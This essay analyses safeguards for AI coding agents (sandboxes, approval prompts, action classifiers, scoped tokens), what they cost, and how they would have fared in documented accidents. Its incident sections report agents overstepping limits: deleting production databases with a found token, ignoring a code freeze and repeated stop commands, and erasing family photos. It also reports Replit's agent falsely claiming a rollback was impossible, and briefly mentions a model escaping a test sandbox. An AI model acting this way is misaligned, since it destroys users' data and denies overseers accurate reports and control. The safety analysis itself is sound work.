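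Anthropic responds to the worry by saying that its well-tested isolation held. The virtual machine software, system-call filters and container software it uses were built to resist human attackers, who have spent years trying to break them. Anthropic had written the parts that failed itself, such as the proxy that checked addresses and the code that read project settings too early. It therefore advises developers to use established tools for containment and to distrust their own additions. Its fix for Cowork is another custom proxy, which by the company's own reasoning deserves particular scrutiny.

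Later cases offer some support. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorts the year's headlines about escaped AI into four groups. In three of them, Miner places the weak point in the surrounding infrastructure: a containment system that an OpenAI model exploited, a misconfigured evaluation involving Anthropic and the security company Irregular, and a handoff of trust to the host computer in Cursor. The fourth was a controlled study.

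A model can escape its limits by exploiting a flaw in its containment. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reported in August 2026 that one of OpenAI's models had escaped a testing sandbox and launched a real attack. The engineer who has to fix the flaw needs to know whether it was in a standard component or a custom one, but the distinction matters very little to the company under attack.

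The two claims are compatible, because an agent rarely needs to break through the strongest part of its sandbox. It can use a network address that someone approved, a credential left within reach, or a user's permission to run outside the sandbox. More capable models will probably find such openings more often, so command denylists should be the first safeguard to become less effective. An agent still can't reach a credential kept outside the sandbox unless it breaks out.

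It is less certain how long the standard components will hold. Their good record comes mostly from resisting human attackers, and Anthropic's account covers only its own products. Anthropic has published its sandbox code for outsiders to examine, but nobody has published a count of how often capable agents try to get past such boundaries and fail. So far, virtual machines have a much better record than lists of forbidden commands, but there is good reason to keep the most valuable credentials away from agents confined by either.

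## What each safeguard costs, and when people switch it off

In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had set the agent to act without approval. The researchers think these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. People turn off a safeguard they find too annoying, so how much it disrupts their daily work also affects how much harm it prevents.

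Prompts take up a person's time and leave the agent idle. Limits need setting up and adjusting, and they sometimes block builds and tests. Classifiers use computing power, slow the agent down a little and block some harmless actions.

### The time that prompts take

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If the agent asks for approval 20 times an hour, the average user gets 400 prompts a week. Answering them takes 53 minutes at about eight seconds per decision, as in Yan's study. It takes 3 hours and 40 minutes at 33 seconds per decision, the typical time for the most informative prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested.

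The agent also does nothing while it waits for approval. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent in auto mode at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and Zhou found three pull requests ready in the morning. With manual approval, a single prompt could have stopped it for the night. Zhou also runs three or four sessions at once, which would multiply the prompts.

Cutting the number of prompts reduces the time spent on them by a smaller proportion. Yan's participants who answered ten prompts instead of 18 (44% fewer) spent only 16% less time on them (120 seconds instead of 142), perhaps because the model had already dealt with the easy ones. Those who wrote their own rules needed 129 seconds including the set-up, which was not reliably faster than approving everything.

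### How much sandboxes and classifiers reduce interruptions

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Claude Code's sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing. Cursor, whose code editor has a built-in agent, reported in February 2026 that its agents stopped 40% less often in a sandbox than outside one.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, which uses a classifier, than under the previous default. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the automatic reviewer cut the number of stops from 720 to three.

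The table puts these figures on one scale, assuming that interruptions are spread evenly over the work.

| Change | Reduction in interruptions | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's sandbox | 40% | 1.7 times as long |
| Claude Code's sandbox | 84% | 6 times as long |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 89% | 9 times as long |
| Auto-review at the edge of Codex's sandbox | 99.6% | 240 times as long |

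The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each company started from a different baseline. Codex's 720 stops are those left after its sandbox had let most actions run freely. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and gives roughly 200 times as its general figure. Vorwerck published the auto mode figure a week before auto mode became the default, so it mostly covers people who had chosen the mode or whose employers had chosen it. They may already have been giving Claude longer tasks.

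All four figures also come from companies describing their own products. The best independent measurement is the test by Zhong and colleagues on 112 small file tasks. Inside the project folder, Claude Code without its sandbox asked the user 0.8 times per task, while Codex with its sandbox never asked. On tasks outside the folder, Claude Code asked 1.1 times and Codex 0.8 times. The products differ in other ways, but it makes sense that a sandbox removes most prompts when the work stays inside it and far fewer when the work keeps crossing the boundary. This could partly explain why Cursor's saving was so much smaller than Anthropic's.

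The researchers' script also selected "don't ask again" whenever that option appeared. Someone who approved each action separately would have seen more prompts, especially on repetitive work.

### Setting up a limit and keeping it working

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

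makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, a software firm's notes for its programmers, gives two examples. When Claude Code detects a project built with Rails, a common framework for web applications, its sandbox makes the project's `config` folder read-only. That can interfere when the agent tries to merge two lines of work in Git. The sandbox also makes it hard for the agent to reach a database running on the same computer, which programmers often need for tests. makandra has put workarounds in its standard settings, and still strongly recommends strict sandbox mode, telling programmers that it will probably work for them.

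Teammates who share a configuration can split the work of finding workarounds, while a programmer working alone has to find each one. Both have more of this work to do when a project adds a new tool or service. Even a sensible default can need an exception immediately. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and blocks it from writing to the folder where Git keeps a project's history. This protects the history, but it also stops the agent from committing its finished work.

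Failed commands also take time. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex averaged 1.4 tool calls per task inside the project and 2.1 outside it, because it often had to rerun a command without the sandbox. Claude Code needed about one in both places. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands without the sandbox led some users to turn it off altogether.

Lists of approved commands need even more attention. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company with 550 employees, told Vorwerck about curating such lists by hand and then having the harness reject commands that chained several programs together. Cursor explains in *Agent Sandboxing* that it built a sandbox for its agent instead of using very detailed allowlists. A sandbox that limits access to files and the network needs fewer entries than a list of every useful command.

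### What isolation hides and what it breaks

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors each computer for signs of an intrusion. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also kept the security software out, so it could detect only one opaque process.

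Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. If the agent starts copying unusual files inside the virtual machine, administrators may find out too late to intervene. A company whose rules require visibility into every machine might reject the product, even though the virtual machine protects the employee's files better.

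The virtual machine also made Cowork less reliable, so Anthropic moved the loop that runs the agent outside it. Before the move, if the virtual machine failed to start, Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic considers the move's effect on security minimal.

Anthropic also moved the add-on servers out of the virtual machine, where they had been harder to audit and could break when Anthropic updated it. Both moves fixed practical problems by confining less of the product.

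Lighter isolation starts faster but can also fail. Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay because it uses features already in the operating system, whereas Cowork has to boot a virtual machine. In May 2026, Cursor users reported sandboxes that failed to start on certain versions of macOS and Linux or could not look up network addresses.

### Tokens, delay and mistaken blocks

Each review by a classifier uses tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which cost money. Anthropic says auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call. In August it stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens, and it planned to do the same for other customers.

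A customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, that the reviewing model accounted for a surprisingly large share of the 12,092 turns on the company's usage dashboard. This is only one report, and a short review uses far fewer tokens than a turn in which the agent writes code. But the post shows that customers can find the cost hard to understand or predict.

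The agent can't continue until the classifier answers, so delay matters. Gomes and McPeak describe how Cursor tried to keep its own classifier fast in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Cursor chose a small model, but found that models set to reason less were not always faster, because a model that applied the rules poorly could take longer to reach a worse answer. It also ran the classifier over the agent's existing connection to avoid an extra round trip before every review. When a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show what it will do, the classifier can open files to make a better-informed decision, but each file it reads adds to the delay.

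Neither company gives the delay in seconds, but both limit it by reviewing only some actions. Cursor's allowlists and sandbox handle many commands before they reach the classifier, and Claude Code skips the classifier for most edits within a project.

In March, Anthropic measured a 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks on harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 300 harmless calls would be blocked about once. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. Before that, some of Cursor's business customers had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

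At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish either point because it counts blocks of dangerous and harmless actions together.

### The 25% figure for pull requests

Anthropic also reports that, at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic attributes this to fewer interruptions, which is plausible, but the comparison does not show that auto mode caused the difference.

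People chose whether to use auto mode, so the 25% gap may have existed before anyone turned it on. That would be true if the engineers who switched already shipped five pull requests a week, while those who stayed with manual approval shipped four. Heavy users of Claude Code see the most approval prompts, which gives them the most reason to switch. They may also work on projects that divide easily into many small changes.

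Anthropic could test the claim by giving auto mode to randomly chosen teams and comparing their output with other teams' output. Pull requests would still be a rough measure of productivity, because someone has to review each one and two small changes can be worth less than one large one.

### How people get around the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule, such as one that permits a code formatter, does little harm. But Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which permit almost as much. These could be shares of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone with a rule wrote a very broad one, or shares of the users with rules, which would mean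 about a quarter of all active users did.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes both people who once stopped the prompts for a test command and people who never use prompts at all. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which is the clearest sign that people switch the safeguard off. Some of those sessions probably ran in containers, where bypass mode is much safer, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

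Anthropic published these numbers in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so they helped its case. An independent study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found similar habits. Of its 16 participants, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. These shares are rough because the sample was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn.

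The study also tested ConLeash, a system that makes "Always Allow" safer. When a participant chose that option, ConLeash approved only uses within a specific boundary, such as a particular resource, while the ordinary version approved every use of the tool. Participants could still avoid repeated prompts while granting much less access.

### From approving steps to interrupting the agent

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder, reporting on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, writes that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

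Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when the agent goes off track. But part of the rise in interruptions may simply be because users who turn prompts off can no longer stop an action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start.

Watching the agent takes less time than answering prompts, but it only works if the user keeps watching. Someone who has four sessions open or leaves an agent running overnight isn't in a position to interrupt. Anthropic expects drift to become harder to notice as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

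### A simple model of protection

When people switch a safeguard off, a high success rate on paper can be misleading. A simple model takes both into account:

Protection = share of sessions in which the safeguard is on × share of harmful actions it stops in those sessions

If confirmation prompts are on in every session that doesn't begin in bypass mode, they cover 75% of sessions. The real share is lower, because broad allow rules remove many prompts and some sessions use auto mode. At 75% coverage, prompts stop about 10% of harmful actions if users catch them as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did (13.6%). They stop 45% if users do as well as the people in Yan's study who had to approve every action (about 60%).

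No comparable measurements exist for sandboxes, so the sandbox figures below are all assumptions. The strict sandbox blocks more harm but also more builds, and most people turn it off.

| Safeguard | Sessions with it on | Harmful actions stopped in them | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, inattentive user | 75% (assumed from bypass figures) | 13.6% (measured) | 10% |
| Prompt, attentive user | 75% (assumed from bypass figures) | 60% (measured) | 45% |
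| Strict sandbox | 40% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) | 36% |
| Looser sandbox | 90% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) | 54% |

The looser sandbox prevents more harm because people keep it on. The strict one would prevent more only if people used it in more than 60% of sessions. But the strict sandbox needs to be on in only about 11% of sessions to prevent as much harm as the inattentive user's prompts. Even if nobody switched those prompts off, they would stop only 13.6% of harmful actions, and the strict sandbox would match that if it were on in 15% of sessions.

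The same reasoning supports Anthropic's choice of a two-stage classifier, which caught 83% of real overreaching actions. The first stage alone caught 93.4%, but it blocked about one harmless call in twelve. Since 83 is about 11% less than 93.4, the two-stage version protects better overall if the extra blocks from using the first stage alone would drive away more than about 11% of users. Anthropic hasn't published how many would leave, but losing that many seems quite possible with so many mistaken blocks.

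OpenAI made a similar choice when it trained a model to review code. It accepted somewhat more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome.

### Where the model can mislead

The model treats all sessions as equally dangerous. It therefore understates users' protection if they use bypass mode mainly for throwaway projects, and overstates it if they use the mode for long, unattended jobs with wide access. Some evidence suggests that harm is concentrated in sessions where safeguards are off. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that unexpected file deletions by GPT-5.6 were most common when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or automatic review.

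The two parts of the formula can also affect each other. Fewer prompts may make people more willing to leave them on and more careful with each one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval systems, simulated sessions in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of the approval policies changed with the assumed strength of this fatigue, so the study concludes only that fewer prompts help if the remaining ones are those that matter. Removing prompts about payments, for example, would not make anyone safer, even if it saved time.

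The formula also counts a deleted scratch file the same as a deleted customer database, but people often choose their safeguards based on how much harm a mistake could do. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants said they would use a mode like Claude Code's auto mode only for low-stakes tasks. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Vorwerck reports that Kunsman weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Manual approval might therefore be on in only a few of Kunsman's sessions, but they are the ones where a wrong command could do the most damage.

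## What each safeguard would have done in known accidents

In three of the best-documented accidents of 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted a production database, the kind of mistake Kunsman checks for by hand. In a fourth, an agent deleted messages from a safety researcher's mailbox.

The safeguards failed in different ways, although news reports tend to describe such accidents as agents ignoring their safeguards. In one case, no software asked anyone before the deletion. In two others, the user had told the agent to ask, but nothing forced it to. In the remaining case, a person approved the deletion without understanding what it would destroy. A confirmation prompt enforced by software can ensure that someone is asked, but it does little if that person would have said yes anyway.

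| Accident | What the agent could change | Did a person agree? | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database, from a development session | No, and the user had told the agent to show changes first | The user restored it |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | A safety researcher's mailbox | No, and the user had told the agent to wait | Unclear |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | All the infrastructure behind a course website | Yes, in conversation | Amazon restored it after 24 hours |
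| PocketOS, April 2026 | A hosting account, through a token the agent found | No | The hosting company recovered it within about three days |

### PocketOS: no confirmation existed

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how an agent deleted his company's production database on 24 April 2026. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a rehearsal version of the live system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and sent one request to the hosting company, and the deletion took nine seconds.

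Accounts of the accident differ on the hosting company and the credential, but the founder and Railway agree that the host was Railway and the credential was a Railway API token. The token was stored on the user's machine. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that it gave access to the whole account, the broadest access Railway offers.

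Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging, but concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious.

A token limited to staging should have stopped the deletion, because the database belonged to production. But if Crane needed to manage the production site's domains, a production token might have allowed the deletion too. Most of Railway's tokens limit where an agent can act but not which operations it can perform. Crane wants tokens limited by operation as well, so that one made for managing domains can't delete storage. Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it would have prevented the deletion whatever the token's scope.

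How much a prompt would have helped depends on whether Cursor or Railway showed it. Cursor could have shown Crane the command, which contained the word `volumeDelete` and an ID. Someone expecting routine work in staging might have refused any deletion. But the agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and nothing in the command contradicted that. Railway's prompt could have given a much clearer warning by naming the service that used the volume.

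Crane also wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message or email. If Railway had only required the word "DELETE" in the request, the agent could have supplied it.

One of the agent's written rules, which it quoted afterwards, forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. A request to a hosting company isn't a Git command, so an agent that followed this rule could still have deleted the volume.

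At first the loss looked permanent. Crane understood that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

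Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is the safeguard most likely to have prevented the outage, but the company extended it to requests like the agent's only afterwards. Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, long before a delayed deletion would have taken effect.

### OpenClaw: the agent lost the instruction

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. In posts reproduced by Willison, Yue says the inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the session and lost the instruction to wait.

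The agent began clearing out old mail in bulk. Yue used her phone to ask what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, and told it twice more to stop by 6:03. It continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails. The commands in Yue's screenshot refer to trashing messages, so she may have been able to recover them.

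Yue would have lost almost nothing by giving the agent read-only access, because it only needed to read her mail to suggest what to delete. *gogcli* (2026), the documentation for the mail tool in her screenshot, describes a read-only login under which any attempt to change something fails. By default, the tool requests full access to Gmail, which Google says includes permanent deletion. With a read-only login, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without harming the inbox. Yue would have needed to grant more access only when she wanted the agent to carry out its suggestions.

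Google also offers a permission to manage mail without permanently deleting it. With only that permission, the agent could still have moved everything to the trash, but the damage would have been easier to reverse.

An enforced approval prompt would probably have worked too. The harness would have shown it even if the model had lost much of the conversation. Yue would probably have refused, because she objected within about a minute of asking what was going on, and the agent had labelled one of its commands the "nuclear option".

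After the accident, the agent saved a new rule in its memory requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but it is still only an instruction.

OpenClaw's developers improved the emergency stop in version 2026.2.24. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the agent now also halts when a message consists only of "do not do that" or "stop openclaw". Yue's message at 6:01 would now stop the agent, but only after it had removed some mail. Yan points out that a person who intervenes after an agent has started may be too late.

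### Replit: the agent did not follow the instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the system. The agent deleted the production database despite the freeze and despite directions, reported by SFist (2025), to always show proposed changes before making them.

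Replit's agent was working in development, but its commands could reach live data. Amjad Masad, the company's chief executive, called this unacceptable and said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. With that separation, the command that destroyed live data would have destroyed only test data.

An approval prompt enforced by the harness would very likely have stopped the deletion as well. Lemkin wouldn't have needed to understand the command to refuse it, because no changes to the database were allowed during the freeze.

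Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also set out to build a planning-only mode, which would let users work with the agent without risking live code. Such a mode protects the code only if software enforces it. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its Plan Mode. The user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

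Replit's agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have permanently lost data that was recoverable.

### DataTalks.Club: a person agreed without understanding

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine learning. The courses cover Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the infrastructure it manages in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes all the infrastructure on that list.

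Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that on 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code on a new laptop to move another website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised keeping the two sites separate, but he combined them to save about $5–10 a month. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and started building duplicates.

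Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. The command now applied to the live course website, and it deleted the servers, the network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

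In that account, Grigorev writes that he didn't stop the command because the proposal looked logical. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it", and the accompanying summary says he approved the command. He had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so he consented in conversation rather than through an enforced prompt.

Grigorev would probably have approved the command at an ordinary prompt, because the prompt would have shown him the same command he had just seen and thought sensible. He knew what `terraform destroy` does, but not that the state file had changed.

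A prompt that listed what the command would delete might have saved the database. Earlier that evening, Grigorev had realised something was wrong when Terraform's plan showed about a hundred resources to create instead of the five or six he expected. Seeing the production database's name in the prompt could have alerted him too. But according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, an option that skips Terraform's request for confirmation.

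If Claude's credential had covered only the new website, Amazon would have refused to delete the old one, whatever the state file contained and even if Grigorev had noticed nothing. Grigorev told Rootly that separate accounts for development and production would make such an accident technically impossible, but that he didn't want the extra work for a one-person project.

Grigorev chose cheaper protections instead. Amazon now won't delete the database until someone turns off a setting, and Terraform has a similar block. An agent with enough access could still remove both protections, as Grigorev acknowledges, but it would have to take another deliberate step before deleting the database.

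Amazon had deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Its support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program starts a database from the latest automatic backup to check that it works. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself, which takes more effort than clicking "allow" but gives him another chance to see what will change.

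### When the person approved something else

Approval failed in a different way in a similar accident in early 2026, when the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. The agent then deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos.

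In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes the agent's explanation that its script had removed a folder it thought was separate and empty. Davidov had answered reasonably, but the question he was asked didn't mention the photos, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

A separate prompt naming the photo folder probably would have prevented the photos from being deleted. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* now says that Cowork needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes any file, although this protection doesn't cover files Cowork deletes by operating other programs on the screen. But if approval to delete temporary files covers the whole folder, a script can still delete the photos.

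The agent had deleted the photos through the command line, so they weren't in the computer's trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Davidov recovered them with Apple's help, because its iCloud service keeps deleted files for 30 days.

### What a classifier or a copy would have changed

Of the known accidents, the PocketOS deletion is the one an action classifier would most likely have stopped. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent was using a token it had found elsewhere, much like the agent in Anthropic's incident log. A classifier that could read Lemkin's messages would also have had clear grounds to block a database change during a freeze.

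The OpenClaw case is harder because condensing the session could have removed Yue's instruction from the classifier's input as well. But her message at 6:01 plainly withdrew any permission, so the classifier could still have blocked the deletions that followed it.

At DataTalks.Club, a classifier might have treated Grigorev's agreement as authorisation. Under Claude Code's current rules, a general "yes" shouldn't count as authorisation, and Grigorev had told Claude not to touch production. A strict classifier could therefore have blocked the command, but without the tool results it might not have detected that the state file now described the live website.

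A staged copy of the computer's files would have saved Davidov's photos, but it wouldn't have protected databases or mail on other companies' servers. Railway's website let customers review a set of changes before any took effect, but the agent bypassed this staging by sending its request directly to the API.

### How far these cases can be trusted

These four cases, like the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues collected, came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often any safeguard works. They may also make recovery look too easy, because the data was restored in at least three of them, while many losses in the larger collection were permanent. Crane and Lemkin also complained to large audiences, which may have helped them get the companies' attention.

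Each claim about what a safeguard would have done is made in hindsight. It is easy to specify the right token for PocketOS now that we know which one the agent found. A safeguard would also have changed how people worked. If the agent had started with read-only access, Yue might have grown confident after a few good weeks and given it permission to delete. Grigorev might have answered dozens of prompts before the one for `terraform destroy` appeared.

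The main accounts also come from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway also promotes its tools for agents in its account of the accident. Grigorev's account is perhaps the easiest to trust about blame, since he mostly blames himself.

The commands, tokens and database records are better evidence than the agents' explanations. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane published the PocketOS agent's list of the rules it had broken as a confession. A model writes such text after the event, in answer to an upset user, and the text may not describe what caused the action.
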